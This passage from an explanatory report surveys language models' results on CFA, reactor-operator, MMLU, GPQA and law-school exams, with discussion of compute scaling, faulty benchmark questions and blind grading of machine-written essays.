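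The CFA Institute doesn't disclose the share of correct answers needed to pass, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* (2025), and it can differ between sets of questions, so researchers estimate it. In *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2025) required 70% overall and at least 60% in every topic for Level I; 60% overall and at least 50% in every topic for Level II; and an average of 63% across the two kinds of question for Level III. They tested old and new models on 980 mock exam questions. The scores below are for prompts that told the model to reason step by step.

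| Model | Level I | Level II | Level III, multiple choice | Level III, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 64.4% | 48.3% | 52.3% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4 | 80.9% | 69.9% | 65.9% | 58.1% |
| GPT-4o | 90.6% | 73.9% | 68.9% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5 | 96.7% | 92.6% | 75.0% | 71.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 97.0% | 92.0% | 80.3% | 92.0% |

GPT-3.5 failed every level. GPT-4 averaged 62.0% at Level III, one point short of the estimated pass mark, and GPT-4o passed all three levels. GPT-4's Level II result depended on the prompt, and it scored only 55.7% when told to answer without reasoning.

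Language models have passed about one more level of the CFA exams each year in published studies. In studies that began in 2023, GPT-4 passed Level I and failed Level II. In 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus passed both. *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (2025) tested 23 models on mock Level III exams, and many of the leading models passed under a stricter pass mark of 65%.

Level III is the least certain of these results. Patel and colleagues used an exam from a commercial preparation company and had OpenAI's o4-mini grade the written answers. They warn that such graders tend to favour long answers. GPT-4o's written score rose from 46.2% in the 2024 study to 66.7% in theirs, perhaps because the questions and the version of the model had changed. The increase would have changed its result from a fail to a pass.

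In accountancy, which the CFA syllabus calls financial reporting, GPT-3.5 got 25 of 66 Level I questions wrong, GPT-4 got 14 wrong and GPT-5 got one wrong. Ethics has proved harder. At Level II, xAI's Grok 4 made no mistakes in economics or quantitative methods but got 11 of 24 ethics questions wrong. It scored 86% overall, but with two more ethics mistakes it would have fallen below the 50% topic minimum and failed.

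### The reactor operator exam

Nuclear reactor operators in the United States need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Until 2021, candidates sat a Generic Fundamentals Examination on reactor physics, thermodynamics and plant components. It had 50 four-option questions and an official pass mark of 80%, with no rounding up. In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) tested Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model with 31 billion parameters, on 14 of these exams from the March sittings of 2015 to 2021.

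Without any help, the model answered 51.9% of the questions correctly and passed none of the exam papers. Correcting for guessing lowers its score to about 36%. Hwang and colleagues first tried retrieval, using a search program to find relevant passages in the US Department of Energy's training handbooks and add them to the prompt. This raised accuracy to between 62% and 65%, but the model still passed no papers. They also trained the model further on 3,577 questions from the NRC's public question banks, each with a step-by-step explanation written by a stronger model. Training alone gave 75.6% and four passes, and training with retrieval gave 79.8% and eight passes.

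Those eight passes are about what chance would produce at the model's accuracy. If each answer has a 79.8% chance of being right, the number correct on a 50-question paper follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of at least 40 correct is about 57%, or about eight passes over 14 papers. At 75.6%, the same calculation gives about four passes. A model with a true accuracy of 85% would pass about 88% of papers, and one at 90% would pass about 99%, so a candidate has to be well above the pass mark to pass reliably.

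The training set excluded every question whose wording matched one on the test papers. The NRC took 40 of each paper's 50 questions directly from the banks, so this was necessary, but it also made the task harder for the model than for human candidates, who can study the whole bank. Another five questions on each paper were modified bank questions, whose originals could remain in the training set. Hwang and colleagues limit their claims to general knowledge, because operators must also pass a written exam on their own plant and an operating test.

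### Does the supply of text explain the order?

Medicine and law make up a large share of the public text that models learn from, while much of what reactor operators read is in company manuals and regulatory filings. Hwang and colleagues suggest that this helps explain the low starting score. Some comparisons support this explanation. Models of similar size do far better in medicine: MedGemma 27B scored 92.0% on MedQA, and Qwen3.8-27B, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, scored at least 94%. So size alone doesn't explain a score of 52% on the reactor exam.

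The March 2015 paper for boiling water reactors, one of the 14, gives a more direct hint. The untrained model scored 3.7 points below its average for that reactor type, while the trained model with retrieval scored 11.3 points below its own. If the paper were simply hard, the two shortfalls should be similar. Hwang and colleagues infer that the practice questions covered its subjects poorly, so training helped less there.

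Scores also depend on the language of the questions. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (Yang, Vrettos and colleagues, 2026) tested four decision models, which choose among fixed options without writing text, on the same 1,089 medical exam questions in several languages. Every model did best in English and worst in Yoruba, a West African language, where accuracy was 20 to 39 points lower. *HealMed* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3.3 70B fell from 85.3% on MedQA in English to 34.7% in Zulu. But in the same set of tests, Gemini 3 Flash scored between 90.7% and 94.7% across nine languages, including Zulu. A shortage of text in a language hurts some models badly, but stronger models can largely overcome it.

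Other evidence suggests that the supply of text is only part of the explanation. The NRC's question banks and the handbooks are public, so reactor text is scarce only compared with medical text. The training explanations may have taught the model to reason before answering, as well as teaching it about reactors. Switching reasoning on raised Kimi K2.5's score in medicine by nearly ten points. A shortage of reactor text also does not explain why the untrained model scored 71% on questions with a figure and 47% on those without. Hwang and colleagues did not test a frontier model, which might pass without any help.

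In finance, the order in which models passed exams followed the question format. All three CFA levels draw on the same profession's textbooks, but models passed the short questions first, then the long cases, and the written answers last.

The pass mark also affects the order. Under the NRC's 80% rule, Codex would have failed MedQA, and the first pass would have come in 2023 instead of 2022. Under MedQA's 60% mark, the untrained reactor model would have passed one of the 14 papers on its own and 12 with the better of the two retrieval methods. Models passed medical exams early partly because the pass mark is low. Abundant text probably helped too, but separating the two effects would require testing the same models on both exams against an equally demanding standard.

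## Expert baselines: broad knowledge tests and training compute

Each licensing exam covers one profession and has its own pass mark, so it is hard to say whether a model knows more medicine than reactor physics. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) combined questions from 57 subjects in one benchmark, usually called MMLU, and reported a single estimate of expert performance alongside the models' scores. MMLU became the standard test of a language model's general knowledge. Many models of very different sizes have MMLU scores, so researchers have also used it to study how exam scores depend on training compute.

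### What the expert estimate measures

MMLU covers subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice questions for the GRE and the USMLE. The test set has 14,079 questions, with at least 100 in each subject. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. In the original procedure, the prompt contains up to five solved questions on the subject, followed by the new one. The model computes a probability for each of the letters A, B, C and D, and the most probable letter counts as its answer.

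Hendrycks and colleagues gave two human scores. People without special training, hired through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, got 34.5% right. The team estimated the expert score, 89.8%, without having experts sit the test. They used the accuracy of 95th-percentile candidates on the corresponding exams, which was about 87% for the USMLE, and made "an educated guess" where that figure was unavailable.

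The "expert" is therefore someone who beat 95% of the other candidates, in some cases probably a student rather than a working specialist. The measured part of the estimate comes from real exams, while the models answered practice questions that students had copied from the web. The estimate describes a panel with a strong exam candidate for every subject, and it's hard to imagine one person getting near its 89.8% across all 57. A hypothetical specialist who matched the expert estimate in five subjects and the untrained workers in the other 52 would average about 39%, though real specialists would usually do better than the untrained workers outside their field.

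### From GPT-3 to saturation

The table shows how scores rose. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the compute for models up to PaLM. The figure for GPT-4 is a rough estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, with a 90% confidence interval from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The last column corrects for guessing.

| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU | Share known |
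|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2020 | 2.3 × 10^22 | 26.0% | 1% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 43.9% | 25% |
| Gopher | December 2021 | 5.0 × 10^23 | 60.0% | 47% |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 5.0 × 10^23 | 67.6% | 57% |
| Flan-PaLM | 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 (PaLM) | 75.2% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 86.4% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | undisclosed | 87.4% | 83% |
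| *Expert estimate* | | | 89.8% | 86% |

The three smaller versions of GPT-3 scored between 24.9% and 26.0%. The largest version beat the untrained workers, so by this measure a language model had already entered the human range in 2020. It scored 69% in US foreign policy but only 26% in college chemistry, and nine of its ten weakest subjects were mathematics or sciences that rely heavily on calculation. It could state the rule for the order of operations and still calculate (1 + 1) × 2 as 3. The best score in the first round of tests, 48.9%, came from UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained further on other question-answering data.

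Gopher, from Google-owned DeepMind, scored 60.0%, according to *Scaling Language Models* (2021). DeepMind then trained Chinchilla with about the same compute but a quarter of the parameters. Training compute is roughly six times parameters times training tokens, so Chinchilla must have learned from about four times as much text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports that Chinchilla beat Gopher by 7.6 points and passed 90% in four subjects, including sociology and international law. It did worse than Gopher in college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios.

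Google's Flan-PaLM is a version of its PaLM model trained further on tasks phrased as instructions. GPT-4 then came within 3.4 points of the expert estimate, 30 months after the benchmark's publication. After that, scores on the benchmark saturated. In *MMLU-Pro*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) reported that the leading models of early and mid 2024 scored 86% to 87%, with GPT-4o only a point ahead of GPT-4.

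### Faulty questions and the highest attainable score

Models could not have earned some of the missing points, because some MMLU questions are faulty. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 questions from each subject, 5,700 in all. They found faults in more than 9% of the sample and estimated that 6.49% of the full benchmark is faulty. The figures presumably differ because the sample weights all subjects equally, regardless of size.

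In virology, 57 of the 100 questions had a fault, and the answer key was wrong for about a third of the 100. In college chemistry, copying errors sometimes turned the second line of a question into option A, which pushed out option D. One formal logic question counts (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct and the equivalent F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as incorrect. An econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include.

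Let e be the share of faulty questions and q the share of those on which a perfectly informed candidate would happen to match the key. The candidate's expected score is

1 − e + eq.

With e = 0.0649, this comes to 93.5% if q is zero and 95.1% if q is a quarter.

The faults also affect the comparison with experts, because they lower the models' scores, while the expert estimate comes from official exams that didn't contain the copying errors. If GPT-4o and GPT-4 each matched the key on a quarter of the faulty questions, they got about 92% and 91% of the sound ones right, both above the expert estimate. The result depends on that fraction, which could be higher. In professional law and formal logic, models did as well or better on faulty questions than on sound ones, which Gema and colleagues take as possible evidence that the models had memorised the key. If GPT-4o matched the key on half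 of the faulty questions, its accuracy on the rest would be 90%, level with the estimate.

Gema and colleagues also report that removing the faulty questions changes the ranking of models. In virology, Llama 3.1 405B moved from 16th to first, and its score rose from 57% to 93%. The score gains are real, and all ten models they compared made similar ones. The change in rank is less impressive because the two rankings cover different sets of models. The earlier ranks go as low as 56th, so they come from a longer list, while the later ones cover only those ten. On the 43 sound questions left in virology, four models tied for first with 40 correct answers each, and the tenth model had 37.

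### What MMLU-Pro changed

Wang and colleagues blamed the plateau on the faulty questions, the small number of wrong options, and a reliance on recall, which meant reasoning hardly helped. Their replacement, MMLU-Pro, has 12,032 questions in 14 fields.

MMLU-Pro dropped the 5,886 MMLU questions that more than four of eight small models answered correctly. It added science problems from other collections and used GPT-4 Turbo to write more wrong options, up to ten options per question. Experts then removed faulty questions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro flagged "wrong" options that might be right, and the experts checked those too. They found 1,953 such options among the questions from MMLU alone.

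GPT-4o scored 72.6% on MMLU-Pro and GPT-4 Turbo 63.7%, a much wider gap than the point or so between them on MMLU. Little of GPT-4o's drop from 87.4% on MMLU comes from the lower odds of guessing correctly. Its MMLU score corresponds to knowing about 83% of the answers. Knowing the same share on MMLU-Pro, where the chance score is about 11%, would give a score of 85%. The remaining 12 points of the drop must come from harder questions and more tempting wrong options.

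Reasoning matters much more on MMLU-Pro than on the older MMLU. GPT-4o scored 19 points higher on MMLU-Pro when it wrote out its reasoning before answering, while the same technique tended to lower models' scores on MMLU. Wang and colleagues examined 120 of GPT-4o's errors on MMLU-Pro and attributed 39% to flawed reasoning, 35% to missing specialist knowledge and 12% to miscalculation.

MMLU-Pro removed questions that were easy for models, and people may well find different questions easy, so the 89.8% expert estimate for MMLU doesn't carry over. MMLU-Pro is better than MMLU for comparing models with one another but worse for placing them in the human range.

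### Why scores follow an S-curve

MMLU scores stayed at 25% for a long time, rose steeply, then leveled off below 90%. Scores on any bounded test tend to follow this pattern when plotted against the logarithm of training compute.

Suppose that each question has a level of compute above which models usually answer it correctly. Most questions have levels somewhere in the middle, and a few are very easy or very hard. As compute increases, a model passes the few easy questions, then the large middle group, then the few hard ones. The logarithm is the natural scale because the part of the loss above its floor shrinks by the same fraction with every tenfold increase in compute. One common formula for such a curve is

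S(x) = c + (u − c)/(1 + e^(−r(x − m))),

where x is the logarithm of compute to base 10, c is the chance score, u is the highest attainable score, m is the midpoint of the rise and r sets its steepness (the e here is the mathematical constant 2.718, not the share of faulty questions). With invented values of c = 25%, u = 95% and r = 2, the score is 26% two tenfold steps below the midpoint, 33% one step below, 60% at the midpoint, 87% one step above and 94% two steps above. The same tenfold increase in compute adds 7 points, then 27, then 27, then 7.

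The theory of language models doesn't require this exact formula, and other S-shaped curves fit about as well when there are few data points. But any such curve implies that the same increase in compute raises scores by very different amounts depending on where a model starts. A model near the bottom of the curve can get much better at predicting text while its exam score barely changes.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

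Wei and colleagues call an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. One of their examples is MMLU, on which models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did much better.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the scoring method creates most of these jumps. If a model must write a five-digit sum and gets each digit right independently with probability p, the whole answer is right with probability p^5. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, which looks like a sudden new ability. When the researchers counted wrong digits instead, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with size. They also found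 that more than 92% of the jumps claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under exact match or multiple choice scoring, which are both all-or-nothing.

The five-digit argument doesn't apply to MMLU, where each answer is a single letter. Still, a model gets no credit for a multiple-choice question until it ranks the correct option above every wrong one, so the score can hide steady progress. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo name two other sources of false jumps, too few test questions and too few large models. The first is a weak explanation here, because with 14,079 questions the random error on a score near 25% is only about 0.4 percentage points. The second is more plausible, because training compute rises 13-fold between the GPT-3 models that scored 26.0% and 43.9%, with no GPT-3 model in between.

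*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) tested models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on MMLU repeatedly as they trained on the same mixture of text. All three scored about 25% until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores climbed gradually. Models with the same loss got about the same score whatever their size. The value 2.2 depends on the text and how it is split into tokens, so it doesn't carry over to other developers' models.

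Du and colleagues then replaced accuracy with two continuous measures. The first, the probability that the model gave to the correct option, also stayed flat until the loss fell below the threshold. The second was the Brier score, the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the right answer, summed over the options, where lower is better. It improved before the threshold, but a model with no knowledge can improve its score by spreading its probabilities more evenly. Putting all the probability on one random option gives an average score of 1.5, while giving each of the four options 25% gives 0.75.

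This is good evidence that the flat stretch on MMLU is not just a product of the scoring rule. But the scores climbed gradually once they left the floor, so it isn't evidence of a jump. The general dispute over sudden jumps remains open. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that some discontinuities persist under continuous measures, while *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness as contested in October 2026. On an exam, the pass mark also creates a jump, because one more correct answer can turn a fail into a pass.

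A model's result on a single question is harder to predict than its score on a whole test. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely results on each question tracked training compute, using five families of models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU. On a set of school science questions, the probability that a model assigned to the correct answer, out of everything it might write next, had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. That share fell to 40% when the probability was calculated over only the listed options, and scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

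A larger model can miss a multiple-choice question that a smaller model got right, even if it gives the correct answer a higher probability. For example, the probability of the correct answer might rise from 10% to 20% while that of a tempting wrong answer rises from 5% to 25%. Over thousands of questions, many of these reversals cancel out.

### How well compute predicted scores

If the S-curve is right, a curve fitted to small models should predict the scores of larger ones. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) describes a test of this on 36 models spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. The researchers fitted S-curves to the smaller models' scores on MMLU and on BIG-Bench Hard, a difficult selection of BIG-Bench tasks, then compared the predictions with the larger models' actual scores. Over a tenfold increase in compute, the predictions were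 off by 6 points on average.

The forecasting method uses "scaled compute" instead of raw FLOP. It estimates each model's loss from its size and the amount of its training text, then calculates how much compute an ideally balanced model would need to reach the same loss. This measure separates Gopher from Chinchilla, which used the same raw compute but scored 7.6 points apart. A forecast that ignored the balance between parameters and text could therefore be off by more than the method's average error, even when raw compute is the same.

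Predictions for single tasks were worse. Epoch AI predicted over half of them to within 10%, but some predictions were far off, especially for tasks with multiple-choice scoring. Predictions also needed models that had already made some progress, because it is hard to tell from weak models when the steep part of the curve begins. Given the flat stretch that Du and colleagues found, someone who had seen only the three smaller GPT-3 models in 2020 would have had no basis for predicting 43.9%.

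Epoch AI compared models' training compute with their scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that specialists wrote to be hard for non-specialists. Random guessing would give a score of 25%. Most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP scored near that level, and some scored lower because they misunderstood the format. Above 10^24 FLOP, scores rose on average by about 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute, but individual models varied a lot.

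| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 8.1 × 10^23 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 42% |
| DBRX | March 2024 | 2.6 × 10^24 | 30% |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 7.9 × 10^24 | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 7.9 × 10^24 | 45% |
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 51% |

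DeepSeek-V2 scored nine points higher than GPT-4 with about a twentieth of the training compute. Meta trained two 70-billion-parameter models with the same amount of compute. The second, released three months after the first, scored seven points higher, although differences of a few points between such runs can be due to chance.

### From GPT-4 to Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and outside estimates put its training compute at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25. The ratio is 25, and log10(25) is 1.4, so Grok 4 is 1.4 tenfold steps above GPT-4. At 12 points per step, it should score about 17 points higher, or 50%. With the uncertainty in GPT-4's compute, the predicted gain is anywhere from 13 to 21 points. By xAI's own account, Grok 4 scored about 88%, so the actual rise was some 55 points, roughly three times the predicted one.

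Better data and algorithms explain part of the difference. Llama 3.1 405B used less than twice as much compute as GPT-4, which would account for about three more points, but it scored 18 points higher. Meta released it before reasoning models appeared, so most of that gain must have come from its training data and methods.

Reasoning training came next, and Epoch AI estimates that it lets a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute, though the reduction varies between benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond's average slope, that would be equivalent to about 12 points. Reasoning models also do more computation for each question, which doesn't count as training compute. These contributions overlap because reasoning training teaches a model to make use of a longer attempt, so nobody can divide the 55 points neatly among them.

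The 12-point slope may overstate the effect of compute. Larger models tend to be newer, so the average also reflects what developers had learned in the meantime.

### Compute as a predictor in 2026

OpenAI's GPT-5 is the clearest exception to the link between compute and scores. Earlier GPT models were each roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier the same year, and still outperformed it on many tasks.

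Epoch AI's explanation is that developers used to use about a hundred times more compute for pre-training than for the training that follows it. From about September 2024, reasoning methods made that later stage much more productive. In Epoch AI's example, a model that cost $20 million to pre-train and $2 million to train further could match one that would have cost $200 million and $2 million. OpenAI had little time, with rivals gaining on it, and found it quicker to apply these methods to a smaller model than to one the size of GPT-4.5.

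Like GPT-5, most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, even though the compute of the largest training runs was growing about fivefold a year. On a log scale, a threefold increase is about half of a tenfold increase, which corresponds to about six points on GPQA Diamond. So training compute predicted only a small part of the rise in the leading models' scores between 2023 and 2025.

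Compute still predicted scores better when developers kept their methods fixed. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models over eight months in 2024, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow fitted a trend to their scores and extended it to GPT-4.5, which used about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 matched or beat the trend. This is one informal analysis, but it fits the earlier results, in which a curve predicted scores within a family of similar models but not between developers or across years.

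Epoch AI expected the break to be temporary. Compute for reasoning training was growing perhaps tenfold every four months, and at that rate it would soon make up a large share of the total, so further gains would again require more compute overall. In September 2025, Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. Testing that prediction would require an estimate of the training compute for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, and a decision about what to count. If a developer uses a large model to write training text for a smaller one, the large model's compute arguably belongs in the smaller one's total.

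## Written answers and blind grading

A program can mark a multiple-choice test by comparing letters with a key, but an essay needs a grader, who may mark it differently if they know a machine wrote it. The grader may find nonsense because they expect it, or forgive a missed point because a computer's fluent writing impresses them. In blind grading, graders either do not know that a script may come from a machine or do not know which scripts do.

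Researchers have marked models' essays under three sets of conditions. In unannounced mixing, they add machine-written scripts to the pile from a real exam without telling the graders, who therefore apply their usual standard at their usual speed. In announced mixing, the graders know that the pile includes a machine's script but not which one it is. They can't deliberately mark that script up or down, but they may look for it, and the blinding fails if they recognise its style. In open marking, the researcher grades the model's answers knowing where they came from, so suspicion or enthusiasm can affect the mark. In both kinds of mixing, the same people mark the students and the machine, so a harsh grader is harsh to everyone and the model's rank in the class hardly changes.

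### Minnesota and Wharton, 2023

*ChatGPT Goes to Law School* (Choi, Hickman and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT on four final exams with a total of 95 multiple-choice and 12 essay questions. One of four law professors at the University of Minnesota had ChatGPT answer the exams and did no grading. The other three graded its exams shuffled among those of their own students, knowing that some were ChatGPT's. Only the taxation exam, which was entirely multiple choice, needed no blinding.

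| Course | Format | Grade | Rank in class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Law | essays and multiple choice | B | 36th of 40 |
| Employee Benefits | essays | B− | 18th of 19 |
| Taxation | multiple choice | C− | 66th of 67 |
| Torts | essays and multiple choice | C− | 75th of 75 |

The average grade was a C+, on a curve centred on a B+. Those grades would earn credit towards a degree but put a student on academic probation. The other students were strong, since 99% of the school's 2022 graduates had passed the bar exam on their first attempt.

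ChatGPT's essays stated legal rules accurately and contained no typing errors. On a technical short answer about employee benefits law, it beat the class average. It did much worse on questions that describe a situation and leave the student to find the legal problems in it. In constitutional law, it clearly identified only one of five problems and raised prominent doctrines that the course had not covered. In torts, it wrote that liability would depend on whether the defendant had caused the injury, but never discussed whether the facts showed that he had.

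Christian Terwiesch, a professor at the Wharton business school, knew he was marking ChatGPT's answers when he tested it on the final exam of his operations management course. *Would Chat GPT3 Get a Wharton MBA?* (Terwiesch, 2023) reported the results in January 2023. According to Poets&Quants' *ChatGPT Just Passed This Wharton Professor's Final Exam*, he pasted in the first question unedited and would have given an A+ to that answer, about the bottleneck in an iron-ore refinery, and to the next one, about inventory. Knowledge at Wharton reports that he gave the exam a B to B− overall. He told Poets&Quants that the first answer left him "blown away", a kind of reaction that blind marking keeps out of a grade. One exam marked by one professor who knew ChatGPT had written the answers supports the claim that ChatGPT could pass, but not a comparison with his students.

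### Unannounced scripts at Reading

The strictest test took place at the University of Reading, in England, in the summer of 2023. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) set up 33 fake student accounts and used them to submit 63 scripts written by GPT-4 to five psychology modules, which also received 1,134 scripts from real students. Three of the modules asked for four short answers of up to 200 words, and two asked for a 1,500-word essay. Students sat all of these exams at home, with access to their notes and the internet. The markers did not know about the study and followed their normal routine, in which they agree on a standard by marking a few scripts together and a moderator later checks a sample.

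The markers flagged four of the 63 scripts (6%) as suspect for any reason, and mentioned AI in two of those cases. All four were short answers, and the markers flagged none of the 17 essays. They had already heard a lot about ChatGPT, and the school had told them to watch for answers that seemed too good to be true. GPT-4's answers were submitted almost unaltered, so a student who edited them would presumably have been harder to catch.

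GPT-4's marks averaged just over half a degree class above the students', a lead of a little more than five percentage points, since a British degree class spans ten. In one first-year module the lead was nearly a full class. In the final-year module GPT-4 scored below the students, with marks towards the bottom of the range, but it had only three scripts there.

Scarfe and colleagues also estimate an 83.4% chance that the AI scripts would outperform the same number of randomly chosen students. They compared the AI group's median in each module with the median of an equally large random group of students, repeating the draw 100,000 times. The AI group won almost every draw in the four first- and second-year modules and 19% of draws in the final-year one. The overall figure is close to the plain average of those five results, so the three final-year scripts count as much as the 16 scripts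 in a first-year module. It also describes groups, and in groups of 14 or 16 a modest but consistent lead is enough to win nearly every draw. For a single script, the more useful figure is that 16% of students scored above the median GPT-4 script.

Scarfe and colleagues think it very likely that some students in the reference group used AI without being detected. If so, the true gap between GPT-4 and unaided students is unknown.

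ChatGPT came near the bottom of the class at Minnesota, and GPT-4 beat about four fifths of the students at Reading a few months later. The stronger model can't explain the whole difference, because law professors at the University of Maryland gave a version of GPT-4 grades from D to B+ the same year. Students can do well on a 200-word psychology answer with accurate recall and clear prose, but on a law exam they have to notice what matters in an unfamiliar set of facts.

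### From a C+ to an A+ in law school

Andrew Blair-Stanek and his colleagues at Maryland have repeated their tests of language models on law exams as new models appeared, and their series is the best available for dating the rise in grades. In spring 2025 they gave OpenAI's reasoning model o3 eight of their final exams and graded it on the same curve as their students. TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025) gives the results, along with those of GPT-4-turbo from three semesters earlier.

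| Exams | Model | Law school | Grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | ChatGPT | Minnesota | C− to B, average C+ |
| Autumn 2023 | GPT-4-turbo | Maryland | D to B+ |
| Spring 2025 | o3 | Maryland | three A+s, an A, an A−, two B+s, a B |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Maryland | two A+s, three As, two A−s, a B+ |

Across the two schools, language models went from a bare pass to the top grade in about two and a half years. The schools' curves and students differ, but at Maryland alone the models' grades rose from D–B+ to B–A+ in about 18 months.

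Two of o3's lowest grades are weak evidence about its legal ability. It got a B in administrative law because its training data ended before the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision, which overruled *Chevron*, the precedent that had required courts to defer to government agencies on unclear statutes. A student who didn't know about the most important ruling in the field would lose marks too. In Secured Transactions, the professors forgot to give o3 a key part of the instructions. On a third exam, they also gave it the professor's full class notes, about 70,000 words, and it did slightly worse.

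The professors said their 2025 marking was not truly blind. To fix that the next semester, they planned to have the registrar paste the model's answers into the normal exam software, and to tell the model to make occasional spelling and grammar mistakes, as students do under time pressure. The deliberate mistakes are a sensible precaution, because Choi and colleagues had found ChatGPT's essays "perhaps even suspiciously" well crafted. The professors might therefore have been somewhat generous in awarding the A+s. But it would take a lot of generosity to lift an ordinary script to the top of a curve, and markers at Reading placed GPT-4 high in the class without knowing that its answers came from a model.

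Progress then appears to have stopped. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026) reproduces the professors' abstract, which gives the GPT-5.5 grades in the last row of the table. (The blog prints the two A−s as As, apparently having lost the minus signs.) GPT-5.5 ran at a higher reasoning setting than o3, but the professors concluded that it had not noticeably outperformed o3 and had arguably done worse.

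Whether grades have plateaued depends on how they are counted. If an A+ is worth 4.33 grade points, an A 4, and each step down a third of a point less, o3 averaged 3.79 and GPT-5.5 averaged 3.92. Without the two exams that went wrong for known reasons, o3's average rises to 4.00. Because an A+ is the highest grade, a model that already has several can improve only on its weaker exams. The professors acknowledge that the apparent plateau may be noise in a small sample.

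### How far essays lag behind multiple choice

In the Minnesota study, ChatGPT's essays averaged the 17th percentile of the class and its multiple-choice answers the 7th. The multiple-choice result was lower partly because ChatGPT was weak at arithmetic. On the taxation exam, it correctly answered 8 of 29 mathematical questions, about what guessing would give, and 16 of the other 31.

On the bar exam, GPT-4 ranked much higher in multiple choice than in the written parts. *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023) found a similar split when law students took exams with and without GPT-4. Access to it significantly improved their performance on simple multiple-choice questions but not on complex essay questions.

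Models have since reached the top of the scale on multiple-choice exams, but not on essays. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) documents a perfect score on an officially released version of the law school admission test. GPT-4 had scored 163 out of 180 on the LSAT three years earlier. On essays, GPT-5.5 missed the top grade on six of its eight Maryland exams, although it clearly ranked among the better students on most of them. Written answers also clearly lag behind multiple choice on legal exams in some other countries, including Japan and India.

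Applying rules to facts was ChatGPT's main weakness in 2023, and the o3 results suggest that newer models have largely overcome it on American exams. A recent change in the law held o3 back in administrative law, but a search tool could supply that information.

### Noise, selection and help from people

Part of the difference between any two essay marks comes from the graders. They tire, and the marks they give early scripts influence later ones, as law professor Eric Posner points out in the University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?*. He thinks every exam probably has "a distribution of reasonable grades". If fair marks for the same script have a standard deviation of σ, the average over n exams has a random error of about σ/√n. With σ at one grade step, or 0.33 points (an invented value), an average over Maryland's eight exams is uncertain by about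 0.12 points. The difference between two such averages is uncertain by about 0.17 points, which is more than the 0.13 points between o3 and GPT-5.5. Reading's 63 scripts give a steadier average, though not as steady as 63 unrelated scripts would, because GPT-4 answered the same few questions many times.

A language model writes a different answer each time, so a researcher who keeps only the best of several answers will report a higher mark than the model would normally earn. If the marks follow a bell curve, the best of two attempts beats the average by 0.56 standard deviations, the best of five by 1.16 and the best of ten by 1.54. With a standard deviation of five marks, also an invented value, keeping the best of five would add about six marks, as much as GPT-4's whole lead at Reading. Scarfe and colleagues avoided the problem by submitting every answer that GPT-4 produced.

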